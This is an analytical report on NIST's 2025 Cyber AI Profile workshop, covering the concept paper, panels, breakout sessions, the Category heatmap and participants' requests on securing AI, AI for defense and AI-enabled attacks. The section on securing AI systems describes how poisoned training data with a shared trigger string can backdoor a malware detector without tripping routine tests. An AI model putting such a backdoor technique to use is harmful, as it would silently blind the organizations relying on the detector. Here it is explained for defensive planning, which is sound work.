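# NIST's April 2025 Cyber AI Profile workshop and its summary report, IR 8578

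## What NIST proposed before the workshop

On April 3, 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a one-day workshop on how artificial intelligence (AI) changes cybersecurity. NIST wanted advice on a possible guide, the Cyber AI Profile, that would help organizations protect their AI systems, use AI for defense and withstand attackers who use AI. NIST published its summary of the discussion on August 3, 2026, as NIST Interagency Report (IR) 8578, the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026). By then it had published a preliminary draft of the guide, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025).

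The workshop summary matters because NIST cannot compel companies to follow its guidance. Organizations choose whether to adopt it, and they are more likely to do so if they helped shape it. Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone (2024) write in *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, a draft manual for writing guides of this kind, that the effort of finding consensus is often as valuable as the resulting publication. The summary also lets outsiders compare the discussion with the draft guidance.

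The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in Rockville, Maryland, hosted the workshop and is developing the profile. The center belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Department of Commerce. In the slides for the *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2025), NIST described the center as a hub where experts from industry, government and universities work on pressing security problems. An executive order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, and the NCCoE's project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*.

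### The Cybersecurity Framework and its profiles

The proposed guide builds on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which first appeared in 2014. Version 2.0, which NIST (2024) published in February 2024, is a structured list of cybersecurity outcomes for organizations of any size or sector. An outcome is a state that an organization should reach, such as having an up-to-date inventory of its software, and each organization decides how to reach it.

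The list, which NIST calls the CSF Core, has three levels. At the top are six Functions:

- Govern: set the strategy, policy and responsibilities for managing cyber risk.
- Identify: know the organization's assets, suppliers and risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyze possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident.
- Recover: restore whatever the incident damaged.

Below the Functions come 22 Categories, and below those 106 Subcategories, which hold the specific outcomes.

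In the Subcategory GV.SC-01, GV stands for Govern and SC for the Category on supply chain risk, which is the risk that reaches an organization through its suppliers' products and services. To achieve GV.SC-01, an organization sets up a program for managing that risk, with a strategy, objectives, policies and processes, and gets its own stakeholders to agree to them. A bank that rents a language model from an outside company, for example, would have to include that company in the program. But GV.SC-01 doesn't mention banks or AI, or specify what the bank should ask the model's supplier. NIST provides that kind of detail in two online supplements: Implementation Examples, which are short sample actions, and Informative References, which link each outcome to relevant standards, guidelines and regulations.

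The Core also does not rank its outcomes, and NIST warns that their order and number do not indicate importance. An organization with a limited budget therefore has to decide for itself which of the 106 outcomes to work on first, and profiles help it do so.

NIST defines a Community Profile as a "baseline of CSF outcomes" created and published to address interests and goals that a number of organizations share. It usually concerns one sector, technology or type of threat. Pascoe and colleagues recommend that it give each outcome a priority level, a rationale for that level and a set of Informative References. A company can then use it as the basis for its Target Profile, a private list of the outcomes it wants to achieve. The company compares that list with its Current Profile, which records what it already achieves, and plans how to close the gaps.

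The CSF gives everyone the same unranked outcomes, and a Community Profile ranks and explains them for organizations in a shared situation. Two other NIST documents are easy to confuse with these. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers the risks of AI to individuals, organizations and society, of which cybersecurity is only a part. "Secure and resilient" is one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI it lists, alongside safety, privacy, fairness and others. A hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly is a problem under the AI RMF even if nobody has attacked it. Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy controls, the concrete safeguards an organization applies to its systems. It is far more detailed than the CSF, and an organization may need several of its controls to achieve a single Subcategory.

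None of these documents by itself binds private companies. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the CSF, updated in August 2026, NIST says that it is not a regulatory agency and that most organizations use the framework voluntarily. Executive Order 13800 of 2017 made the CSF mandatory for federal agencies. Some companies also require it of their customers or suppliers, so a contract can oblige a small firm to use the CSF even though no regulator does. NIST does not certify anyone, but one benefit it listed at the workshop was that a Cyber AI Profile would let organizations demonstrate "a degree of commitment and trustworthiness" by reference to a common set of outcomes.

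### The concept paper of February 2025

NIST published its proposal on February 14, 2025, in the *Cybersecurity and AI Workshop Concept Paper*, and asked for comments by March 14. In its email notice, *Share Your Thoughts*, NIST wrote only that it was "considering" a Community Profile for AI. The concept paper also mentions that others had suggested instead a community profile of the AI RMF, or a set of crosswalks (tables that match entries in one framework to those in another) between the AI RMF and various cybersecurity documents.

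The paper opens with four observations from NIST's dealings with people in the field. The field had no consistent vocabulary for, or agreement on, how advances in AI should inform an organization's cybersecurity strategy. Security staff had to deal with the new risks while keeping daily operations going. They would benefit from neutral guidance that helped them set priorities. The fourth and most important observation was that AI brings new challenges with potentially major effects, but advances in AI "do not necessarily require fundamental changes to the way organizations address cybersecurity." Existing standards and practices can still work if organizations apply or modify them to deal with AI specifically.

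The proposal depends on this point. A Community Profile ranks and explains outcomes that are already in the CSF, so it is a sensible tool only if those outcomes cover most of what AI requires. The concept paper presents the point as an impression from conversations, does not try to prove it, and uses the word "necessarily" to allow for exceptions. NIST has acted consistently with it since. In August 2026 the agency still had no immediate plans to update the CSF Core to address AI, and it gave examples of existing Subcategories that already apply. The outcome on software inventories (ID.AM-02) extends to AI software, and the one on supplier risk (GV.SC-07) extends to AI tools from third parties.

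The concept paper proposes that the profile concentrate on three sources of risk.

Securing AI system components concerns the AI that an organization brings into its own infrastructure. The models can be vulnerable, and they come with new data pipelines, wider access permissions and revised contracts with outside providers. Staff need new training, and the organization has to revise what it counts as normal network activity, because AI systems generate their own traffic.

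Thwarting AI-enabled cyber attacks deals with adversaries' use of AI. NIST worried that AI makes it easier for them to exploit vulnerabilities and to develop attacks tailored to a particular organization. The threat applies to every organization, including those that don't use AI.

Security tools with AI features can help an organization respond to cyber threats more efficiently. NIST also listed drawbacks: more infrastructure to monitor, too much reliance on AI detection when a threat is previously unknown, and tools that do not fit the organization's needs or data.

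These areas overlap. An AI tool that scans a network for intruders is part of the defense and is also an AI system that somebody has to secure. The areas are probably best understood as three reasons to read the same list of outcomes, since one Subcategory can matter for all three.

On scope, NIST asked readers whether to adapt cybersecurity guidance to AI or AI guidance to cybersecurity, whether the three areas were the right ones, and whether anything was missing. It also asked which existing guidance to include, which gaps to fill, and which outside groups and emerging standards to take into account. Another question was "Should AI design and implementation failures be included?" A model that gives a wrong answer because its developers trained it badly can do as much damage as one that an attacker has tampered with. Leaving such failures out would mean that security teams had to look elsewhere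 for help with them, but including them would extend the profile well into subjects that the AI RMF covers.

How to connect the frameworks was the other large open matter. Security, privacy and AI specialists each tend to work from a different NIST document, and NIST wanted all of them to be able to use the result. Its initial proposal was a single profile based on the CSF, with links to the AI RMF and to the NIST Privacy Framework, the equivalent document for privacy risk. The concept paper sketches some other arrangements:

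- Three separate profiles, each starting from one framework and pointing to the relevant parts of the other two.
- One CSF profile with shared concepts from the other frameworks mapped to individual Subcategories. NIST thought this would serve more as a reference than as an explanation of how to manage the different kinds of risk.
- One combined profile for an activity that all three frameworks cover. NIST was already exploring this for data governance.

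It did not choose among them, and noted that the best path might be a combination.

### The written comments

Some of the organizations that replied have made their views public. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, agreed with NIST's central premise that AI does not in itself require a fundamental change of approach, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros*. The security company CrowdStrike also commented, and it restated its position in a later submission on the *NIST Privacy Framework*. There it supported the idea of a Cyber AI Profile and recommended that NIST harmonize and map its documents where possible.

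The Internet Security Alliance and the National Association of Corporate Directors argued in a joint filing that placing AI risk within the CSF could be a "force multiplier" for security, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *Security and corporate directors groups urge NIST to focus on enterprise risk*. They wanted the profile to focus on enterprise risk, which means weighing cyber threats together with the financial, legal and other risks that a company's leaders manage.

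NIST summarized the comments on a single slide at the workshop. The main finding was "broad support" for the approach, both for the three areas and for starting from CSF 2.0. That support is hard to weigh because the slide doesn't give the number of comments or identify the commenters, and people who respond to a call about a CSF profile probably already use the CSF.

Commenters also urged NIST not to duplicate existing work. Friedman (2025) reported in *NIST launches work to develop artificial intelligence profile of cybersecurity framework* that Katerina Megas, the first-listed author of IR 8578, stressed this in her remarks that morning and said existing frameworks should be extended to cover risks specific to AI. Commenters agreed less on which frameworks to use. They were interested in mapping concepts between the CSF, the Privacy Framework and the AI RMF, and some also wanted the AI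 RMF integrated into the profile. The slide also lists a similar need relating to SP 800-53. NIST now has a separate project for that, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which adapts the SP 800-53 controls to AI.

Data and supply chain security stood out among the topics raised. Commenters regarded data as both the "crown jewel" of AI and its weakest link, and asked NIST to consider it within the scope of securing AI. This is presumably because a model's behavior depends on its training data, so an attacker who can alter the data can alter the model, and the data may also be confidential. The slide also calls the security of the AI supply chain the next big battleground. An organization that builds on someone else's model inherits whatever went into it, and often has little means of checking.

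Commenters also raised a looser group of concerns, including data centers, keeping a human in the loop (having a person review or approve what a system does), governance frameworks that hold AI products to security and compliance requirements, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or sending messages). NIST had not mentioned agents in its February description of the three areas. Commenters also asked for practical help implementing the profile, including training and tools.

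The last item on the slide is a request to differentiate between AI-augmented and AI-native attacks, terms NIST did not define there. Presumably an AI-augmented attack is a familiar one that AI makes cheaper, faster or more convincing, such as a flawlessly written fraudulent email, while an AI-native attack could not exist without AI. If so, the distinction bears directly on NIST's premise. An organization can mostly counter AI-augmented attacks by doing what the CSF already recommends, only sooner and more thoroughly. The existing outcomes would be most likely to fall short against AI-native attacks.

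## How the workshop ran and how it was recorded

Katerina Megas, who leads NIST's work on the profile, presented these comments in a half-hour talk near the start of the workshop. NIST's slides listed three goals for the day: to "solidify" the direction of the profile, to clarify what the commenters had written, and to hear more from participants. In February NIST had only been "considering" a profile, so the first goal suggests that by April it had more or less decided to write one.

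NIST streamed the morning online, where anyone could watch without registering and email questions. The afternoon, when participants discussed the profile's content in detail, was open only to people in the building. NIST limited in-person attendance to the first 150 people to sign up, according to its *Event Registration* (2025).

### The morning panels

The first discussion was a 20-minute "fireside chat" on how the CSF and the AI RMF should work together, a question the concept paper had left open. Dan Caprio of the law firm DLA Piper moderated, and the speakers were Stephen Quinn and Martin Stanley of NIST.

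Two 45-minute panels followed. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST moderated the panel on protecting AI systems, with speakers from Google, Databricks (which sells a data and AI platform), Protect AI (which sells tools for securing AI models) and stackArmor (which helps companies meet federal security requirements in the cloud). Stanley moderated the panel on how attackers and defenders use AI, with speakers from the security companies CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Trend Micro, and from OpenPolicy, which helps technology companies deal with government policy.

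Seven of the eight panelists worked for companies that sell security or AI products or services. People in those jobs see many attacks and know the available tools well, but their employers stand to gain if federal guidance recommends the kind of thing they sell. Nobody on either panel came from a hospital, bank, power company or other organization that mainly buys AI, although NIST wants the profile to serve such organizations too.

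### The breakout sessions

After lunch the participants split into three groups, by the color of a sticker on their badges, and rotated through three rooms. Each room had its own topic, or track, and held 55-minute sessions, so everyone who stayed all afternoon could speak on all three. The facilitators, Hillary Tran, Jon Davis and John Dombrowski, came from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

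Track A dealt with the three Focus Areas, the profile's main subjects. Participants reviewed NIST's concept paper wording for each area and could propose alternatives. NIST also asked which system components the profile should cover on securing AI, and whether to treat business risk separately from cybersecurity risk. On AI-enabled attacks, it asked what defenders should do differently. On AI for defense, it asked how to tell whether the new tools work.

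Track B covered how organizations would use the profile and what it should contain to be useful to them. NIST wanted to know whether to include priorities for individual CSF Subcategories, explanations of what AI changes about each outcome, references to other guidance, and mappings to other frameworks. The topic of mappings raised the morning's question about the AI RMF again.

In Track C, participants went through the CSF Core one Function at a time to identify the outcomes that matter most for AI. NIST had prepared a heatmap of its initial answer for them to react to.

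If all 150 places were taken, each session had about 50 people and roughly a minute for each person. That is enough time to collect a wide range of concerns but probably not to work through many disagreements.

The breakouts ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or whom the speaker works for. NIST asked people to give their name and organization before speaking, so others in the room knew who was talking. It also prohibited recording in Track A. The rule makes it easier for, say, a security manager to admit that their company has lost track of which AI tools its staff use, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a suggestion came from that manager or from someone selling a product that would solve the problem.

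### The Track C heatmap

The heatmap was a table that gave each of the 22 CSF Categories a score between 0 and 1, color-coded from low to high. NIST described the score as the Category's "degree of emphasis/potential priority." NIST drew the scores from published guidance on AI security before the discussions began, so they do not reflect participants' votes or opinions.

NIST first collected publications by research organizations, nonprofits and technology companies. It then checked whether CSF 2.0 addressed the threats and mitigations (protective measures) they described. Finally, it matched the mitigations to CSF Subcategories and assessed how well the publications covered each Subcategory. For example, a recommendation to encrypt training data would presumably count toward a Subcategory on protecting stored data, and so toward the Data Security Category.

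NIST sorted its example sources into two groups. The "concept documents" came from organizations that research or publish guidance on technology and security policy: the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Institute for Security and Technology, and R Street. The "mapped documents" came from Databricks, Google, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the software security nonprofit OWASP, and MITRE, whose ATLAS is a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. Judging by the labels, only the mapped documents contributed to the scores.

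| Function | Scores of its Categories |
|---|---|
| Govern | Supply Chain Risk Management 0.5; Organizational Context 0.3; Risk Management Strategy 0.1; Roles and Responsibilities 0.1; Policy 0.1; Oversight 0.1 |
| Identify | Asset Management 0.7; Risk Assessment 0.4; Improvement 0.2 |
| Protect | Data Security 1.0; Platform Security 0.6; Identity and Access Control 0.5; Infrastructure Resilience 0.5; Awareness and Training 0.3 |
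| Detect | Adverse Event Analysis 0.5; Continuous Monitoring 0.4 |
| Respond | Incident Management 0.1; Reporting and Communication 0.1; Incident Analysis 0.0; Incident Mitigation 0.0 |
| Recover | Recovery Plan Execution 0.0; Recovery Communications 0.0 |

The guidance NIST collected was mostly about prevention. Data Security got the highest possible score, followed by Asset Management (knowing what systems, software and data the organization has) and Platform Security (looking after the hardware and software themselves). No Category under Respond or Recover scored above 0.1.

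Those low scores have at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for the profile. Ordinary incident response may work well enough for AI models that AI security guides had little to add, in which case the profile could cover the subject briefly. Or perhaps nobody had yet worked out what responding to an attack on a model involves, in which case this is where organizations most need help. The scores don't show which explanation is right. NIST put the matter to participants by asking whether the heatmap emphasized the right Categories and whether the existing literature lacked any critical mitigations.

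The numbers are also hard to interpret because NIST did not include a formula on the slides. The 1.0 for Data Security could mean that every source covered it thoroughly, or only that it received more recommendations than any other Category and NIST scaled the rest to match. The scores can't be the share of the five mapped sources that mention a Category, since that would produce only multiples of 0.2. NIST wanted to find the most important outcomes for each of the three Focus Areas, but it gave each Category a single score. ATLAS, one of the mapped sources, concerns attacks on AI systems. If the other mapped sources have a similar emphasis, the heatmap is much more informative about securing AI than about withstanding attackers who use it.

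Databricks and Google supplied panelists as well as source documents, and MITRE supplied the facilitators as well as ATLAS, another of the sources. Any agreement with the heatmap from participants would therefore be weaker support for it than agreement from people with no connection to the sources.

NIST said it made the heatmap to help discussion and that the table was "not intended to be used for any other purpose." The heatmap is best treated as a summary of what a handful of organizations had written about by early 2025, and as the starting point from which NIST asked people to think about priorities.

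### The published record

In the last 20 minutes of the day, the three MITRE facilitators gave the first summary of the breakouts, a spoken report on their tracks to everyone still in the building. NIST said it would next analyze what it had heard and work out what else it needed for a public draft.

The event's web page, NIST's *Cyber AI Workshop #1* (2025), links to the slides, a recording and a later blog post. The recording was online by April 21, 2025, and presumably covers the morning, which NIST streamed.

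A written summary took much longer. In a May 2025 NIST blog post, *Cybersecurity and AI*, Pillitteri told readers to look out for the "soon to be released Workshop Summary Report." The post is undated, but Friedman (2025) covered it on May 23 in *NIST outlines next steps for finding linkages between cyber and artificial intelligence*. The following week, according to MeriTalk, Megas told a conference that stakeholders had asked NIST to drop its habit of holding a workshop, going quiet for several months and then releasing a draft. Megas hoped instead to meet every few weeks or every month with the project's community of interest, which anyone could join.

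At the same conference, Megas said transparency about AI models was one of the main things NIST had heard in the breakout sessions. Livesay (2025) also quoted the remark in *NIST looks to frame AI cybersecurity efforts around supply chain, transparency issues*. Few other public statements tie a theme specifically to the breakouts.

On July 31, 2025, nearly four months after the workshop, NIST published a preview of the summary as a blog post, *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*. The post lists ten themes, from enterprise risk management to data governance, with a short paragraph on each, followed by eight examples of security measures designed for AI. NIST presented it as an interim account while work on the full summary continued. The first online working session was five days after the post appeared, so people who had missed the workshop could also use it to prepare.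 Friedman (2025) reported on the preview the day after it was published, in *NIST reviews major takeaways from April workshop*. A later MeriTalk article wrongly gives July 31 as the date of the workshop itself.

The full summary, IR 8578 by Megas and colleagues, came out 16 months after the workshop. Megas is the only one of its three authors from NIST. The other two, Bronwyn Patrick and Julie Snyder, work for MITRE and had also worked on the blog post. Snyder had earlier helped write NIST's manual on Community Profiles. As is usual for this kind of document, the organizations that planned and ran the workshop also wrote the report.

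In the abstract of IR 8578, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, Megas, Snyder and Patrick (2026) write that participants explored questions and comments arising from the concept paper, but they don't name any themes. NIST published IR 8607, a report on its second workshop, held in January 2026, on the same day. The two reports are easy to mix up because their titles are nearly identical. In the abstract of IR 8607, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) list themes including governance challenges, the need for consistent AI terms, and whether the profile can stay stable over time.

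By August 2026 the preliminary draft had been public for nearly eight months. When it appeared, readers could check it against the workshop using only the blog post, the slides and the recording. The order of publication also affects how much weight to give each document. The blog post shows what NIST had taken from the workshop before it published any of the profile. NIST finished IR 8578 when the draft already existed, and the report's account of the discussion may partly reflect what came of it.

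### What the summaries can show

A summary without names or numbers is good evidence that a topic came up and that the organizers thought it important, but much weaker evidence of how many people held a view, or which people. In the blog post, NIST wrote that participants "generally agreed" on one point, "stressed" another and "called for" a third. "Generally agreed" might mean that nearly everyone in all three groups said so, or that a few people did and nobody objected. NIST also did not separate the panels from the breakouts, so a reader can't tell a panelist's prepared remarks from a complaint raised independently in three rooms. The post contains hardly any disagreement. There may have been little, but lists of themes tend to leave it out.

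The Chatham House Rule explains why the report doesn't name participants, but NIST could still have included numbers. It could have written that about a third of the participants wanted something, or that most of them worked for vendors, without identifying anybody. NIST has since begun to collect this kind of information, and its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) include anonymous polls, one of which asked participants what sector they worked in. In the same slides, NIST reduced the results of the April 2025 workshop to three lines: the workshop "validated" the direction of the profile, identified critical topics, and proposed priorities and resources. The validation is not very surprising, since NIST had gone into the workshop intending to solidify that direction.

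Attendance is also unclear. O'Reilly and Rigopoulos (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report for NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Program*, report "thousands of participants" across the workshop and the later working meetings, but do not give separate figures. Because the workshop had only 150 in-person places, most participants must have taken part online, and online participants could not join the breakouts.

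Participants' accounts can serve as a partial check. In Zenity's *Why Detection?*, a participant compares the April workshop with a later online session that drew more than 300 people. The participant recalls that people in April mentioned AI agents but did not consider detection especially important, and that by the later session they did. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the recollection about April fits the heatmap, where the two Detect Categories scored only 0.4 and 0.5.

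## What participants asked for

According to NIST's July 2025 blog post, participants generally thought a Cyber AI Profile would be useful and agreed that NIST should start from the CSF. They wanted guidance that would suit organizations of different sizes and risk tolerances and reduce overlap between existing frameworks. Many of their more specific requests fall under one of the three Focus Areas, which NIST later named Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defense) and Thwart (withstanding attacks that use AI).

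NIST gave the breakout groups short definitions that added two details to the concept paper's descriptions. Secure included minimizing data leaks, and Defend included using AI to improve privacy protections.

An AI tool that scans a company's network for intruders can fall under all three areas. Defend covers whether the tool catches more intruders than the company's old one did. Secure covers whether an intruder could tamper with the tool, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. Thwart covers intruders using AI to vary their behavior until the tool stops flagging them, which would be a problem even if the tool contained no AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), separates Secure from Defend in much the same way. Secure applies to all AI systems, including one that forecasts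 demand at a restaurant, while Defend is about what AI can do for security work.

### Securing AI systems

NIST's post ends with eight examples of security measures designed for AI, and all eight appear to belong to this area. Several respond to the worry that organizations often don't know where their AI came from.

Participants discussed both open-source and third-party models, as well as the effects of model changes over time. Few organizations train a large model from scratch. Some download an open-source model and run it themselves. They can keep a fixed copy, so the model won't change unexpectedly, but inspecting its billions of numbers reveals little about how it will behave. Others pay for a model that runs on a supplier's computers. They can hold the supplier responsible, but the supplier may update the model at any time, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Participants also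 wanted to know the origins of the data and of the ordinary software around the model, such as code libraries.

The origins of training data matter partly because of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in that data. An attacker might add samples of malicious software that are labeled as harmless and all contain the same unusual string of text. A model trained on them could learn to classify any file with that string as harmless. It might perform normally on every other file, so routine tests would probably miss the problem.

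One suggested measure was cryptographic signing. The developer uses a secret key to produce a signature for the model file, and anyone who downloads the file can check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the file since the developer signed it. This protects against tampering on the way to the customer, but not against poisoning that happened before the developer signed the model.

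Participants also suggested an AI software bill of materials (AI SBOM), an inventory of the components in an AI system. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned examples, a company with good inventories can look up which of its systems depend on that dataset. But the company relies on its suppliers to disclose what they used, and a supplier that collected its training data from millions of web pages may not have a complete list. Participants suggested certification systems as well, though NIST did not specify in the post who would certify what.

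Feedback loops are a less obvious risk, arising when a model's outputs are used to train it further or to make later decisions. Suppose the intrusion detector retrains every week on traffic it classified as normal. An intruder who starts by stealing a little data and slowly takes more may never trigger an alert, because each week's theft becomes part of the next week's definition of normal. Errors can build up in the same way without an attacker.

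If an AI agent books travel through an employee's account, the company's logs may not show whether the agent or the employee acted, and the agent can use every permission the employee has. Participants wanted organizations to adapt their identity and access controls to such "non-human identities." For example, a company could give each agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs, and switch that account off separately. The participant from Zenity, the agent security vendor, later argued that security teams should treat agents more like human users than like conventional software. Agents were a fairly minor subject in April 2025, but by March 2026 NIST had received more than 80 substantive comments in a separate inquiry into agent security, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

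Participants also asked for incident response plans that distinguish attacks on models from conventional incidents. After a conventional attack, a company might remove the malicious software, fix the flaw that let it in and restore its files. A poisoned model may have no malicious software to remove. NIST's post gives the example of returning to the last known-good version of the model. To do that, the company must have kept earlier versions and must work out when the poisoning began. If it began months ago, the last good version may be badly out of date. The company also has to clean the training data, or the next version will have the same fault. A customer of a hosted model may have no access to earlier versions.

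This request suggests that Respond and Recover scored near zero in NIST's heatmap because the published guidance had neglected them, not because ordinary incident response was good enough. The blog post mentioned incident response and identity management only as examples, but NIST's 2026 slides, *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, list both among the workshop's main themes.

### Using AI for defense

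Participants mostly saw efficiency benefits in using AI for defense. AI can analyze security data faster than people can, and it may let an organization rely less on outside services. The second benefit is uncertain, since many organizations will buy the AI tool from an outside company and depend on that company instead.

Participants also wanted measurable benchmarks to show whether the tools perform as expected, and worried about false positives (harmless events that a tool flags as attacks) and false negatives (attacks that it misses). A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is not enough. Suppose a company's network records a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detection tool flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred is real. If the company's analysts can check 500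 alerts a day and have no way to rank them, they will find about five of the 100 attacks.

If the company makes the tool less sensitive, so that it flags only 80% of malicious events but also only 0.01% of harmless ones, it produces about 180 alerts a day. The analysts can check them all, and they find 80 attacks instead of five, even though the tool misses more. A tool that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of events correctly but catch no attacks. A good benchmark therefore has to report both missed attacks and false alarms, at a realistic ratio of attacks to harmless events, and account for how many alerts the staff can handle.

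Participants wanted a human in the loop, like the analysts in this example, and stressed both human oversight and the training it requires. They said oversight is difficult because an AI system may respond differently to similar inputs, and people often can't tell why it reached a decision. A reviewer who sees only the word "suspicious" beside an event may end up approving whatever the tool recommends. This is one reason participants called for clear documentation of where a security tool's data came from, how its model behaves and how it makes decisions. They were also concerned that the distribution of the data could lead to wrong results. For example, a detector trained on office networks may misjudge the traffic in a hospital.

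Human review also slows the response to fast attacks. According to NIST, participants at the working sessions later in 2025 said the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks made it hard to respond. A company could let a tool disconnect a single laptop automatically but require a person's approval before it shuts down the payment system. The right balance depends on how much damage a mistaken response would do, so it will differ between organizations.

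### Attacks that use AI

Participants had less to say about Thwart, at least in NIST's account, where it shares one of the ten themes with AI for defense. They said AI lets adversaries scale up and automate attacks, and gave phishing, data poisoning and model inversion as examples. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Attackers used to have to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and researching a few victims carefully. With AI, they can send each of those thousands a different, well-informed message. Model inversion means querying a model to reconstruct some of its training data. Data poisoning and model inversion are both attacks on AI systems, so using AI to automate them creates a problem for Secure as well as Thwart.

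In the preliminary draft, Megas and colleagues describe three things that set AI-enabled attacks apart: their speed and scale, how easily adversaries can launch them, and AI's ability to adapt and optimize. None of these is a new kind of damage. For example, a password stolen through a phishing email is equally useful to a thief whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Participants considered automated red teaming and zero-trust principles essential defenses. Automated red teaming presumably means using software to attack one's own systems repeatedly, to find weaknesses before an adversary does. Under zero-trust principles, an organization checks every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside its network. If an employee gives away a password, the thief may still fail a check on the device, or may reach only the few systems that employee uses. Zero trust helps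 much less when a convincing message persuades an employee to make a fraudulent payment, because the request comes from the right person on the right device. Security teams used both methods before the current wave of AI, and AI mainly makes them more urgent.

### Requests that cut across the areas

Participants generally agreed that AI risk is organizational risk, and that companies should manage it through the structures they already use for other major risks. This suggests that many would have preferred not to separate business risk from cybersecurity risk, an option NIST had raised in the breakouts.

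That approach requires different departments to cooperate, and participants named legal, technical, purchasing and governance teams. When a company buys a customer service chatbot, for instance, its lawyers need to know whether the supplier may train on customers' conversations. The purchasing team can negotiate for advance notice of model changes, but only if the technical staff have explained why that matters.

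These groups also need a common vocabulary. Security specialists, for example, usually use "red teaming" to mean a simulated attack on an organization's systems, while AI developers often use it to mean attempts to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. Two departments could each report that they had finished red teaming but have tested completely different things. The request was still current in November 2026, when NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, aimed at "establishing a common language."

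Participants wanted the profile mapped to NIST's other frameworks and to several outside documents, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the forthcoming international standard ISO/IEC 27090, and MITRE's ATLAS. A company that already follows one of these could then see which of its existing work counts toward the profile. But the GDPR is a law and ATLAS is a catalog of attack techniques, so mapping a CSF outcome to either one shows only that they are related. A company that achieves the outcome has not necessarily complied with the GDPR.

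Participants also discussed the need for separate profiles for industries such as healthcare, finance and energy. A hospital and a power company face different dangers if an AI system fails, and a general profile can't cover either in much detail. But each additional profile is another document to maintain and reconcile with the rest, and participants had also asked NIST to reduce redundancy.

Finally, they asked for guidance on how to implement security controls for AI, with references to useful sources. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin to people following the project, NIST attributed its plans for more detailed guidelines to feedback from the workshop. But NIST (2026) reported that participants at the second workshop, in January 2026, asked it to keep the profile from becoming too specific because the technology changes so quickly.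 Putting the technical detail in a separate document that NIST can revise more often is a sensible way to satisfy both requests.

### Whether extending the CSF is enough

Participants accepted the CSF as the starting point but also put "significant emphasis" on the need to supplement traditional security measures with ones made for AI. These positions are compatible if the new measures achieve outcomes the CSF already contains.

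Most of the eight examples fit that description. An AI SBOM extends the inventories already in the CSF. Signed models help manage supply chain risk. The Category on access control covers "authorized users, services, and hardware," and an agent with its own account can reasonably count as a service. An organization with a good security program could therefore fit each of these measures into it without its staff having to learn a new framework.

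One objection is that an outcome may cover a problem in theory and still give organizations little help with it. According to the CSF, organizations carry out a recovery plan to ensure the "operational availability" of affected systems. A poisoned model may stay available the whole time but give wrong answers. A security manager could interpret the outcome broadly enough to include replacing the model, but might well not think of it. The preliminary draft also acknowledges that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and can be difficult to mitigate. In those cases, a list of outcomes can give an organization a goal that nobody has a reliable way to reach.

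This is a good reason to write a detailed profile but a weak reason to abandon the CSF, because a new framework would lack the same techniques. The profile can at least show where AI changes the meaning of an outcome, and NIST can add references as researchers develop better methods.

Some written commenters had wanted NIST to bring in the AI RMF. The case for doing so is different because it concerns harm that no attacker causes. The CSF offers limited help when, for example, a fraud detection model becomes less accurate as customers change their habits. In May 2025, NIST still described its concept paper as a chance to create profiles of both frameworks.

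One argument against full integration is that a security team that has to judge whether a lending model is fair may do that job badly and have less time for attacks. But security is hard to separate from other AI risks. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025) includes "model drift," the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, alongside attacks and unauthorized access in its list of challenges from an August 2025 session on securing AI. Including drift is practical because when a model starts giving strange answers, the company doesn't yet know whether the cause is drift or poisoning, and the security team may have to investigate.

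On balance, the workshop supports extending the CSF, with links to the AI RMF for failures that are not attacks. The CSF needs the most additions for Secure and the fewest for Thwart, where participants mostly recommended established defenses.

### Whether data needs its own Focus Area

NIST asked the breakout groups whether the profile should have any additional Focus Areas. The blog post reports one proposal, a separate area for sensitive data and its use in AI systems, including privacy. Commenters had instead asked NIST in writing to consider data as part of securing AI.

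Supporters of a separate area could point out that data matters to all three existing ones. Companies train their models on it, security tools read employees' messages and network activity, and attackers use stolen personal details to make phishing more convincing. If the topic is split among three areas, nobody may take responsibility for all of it. Some of the most important questions also don't involve intruders, such as whether a hospital has the right to train a model on its patient records, however well it protects them.

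The main argument against a fourth area is that much of it would probably repeat what the other three cover on data security. In the format NIST showed in August 2025, each CSF Subcategory has a row and each Focus Area has a column, and in each cell NIST would explain what AI changes about that Subcategory's outcome. A fourth area would add a column of 106 cells, although data security already has its own rows in the other three columns.

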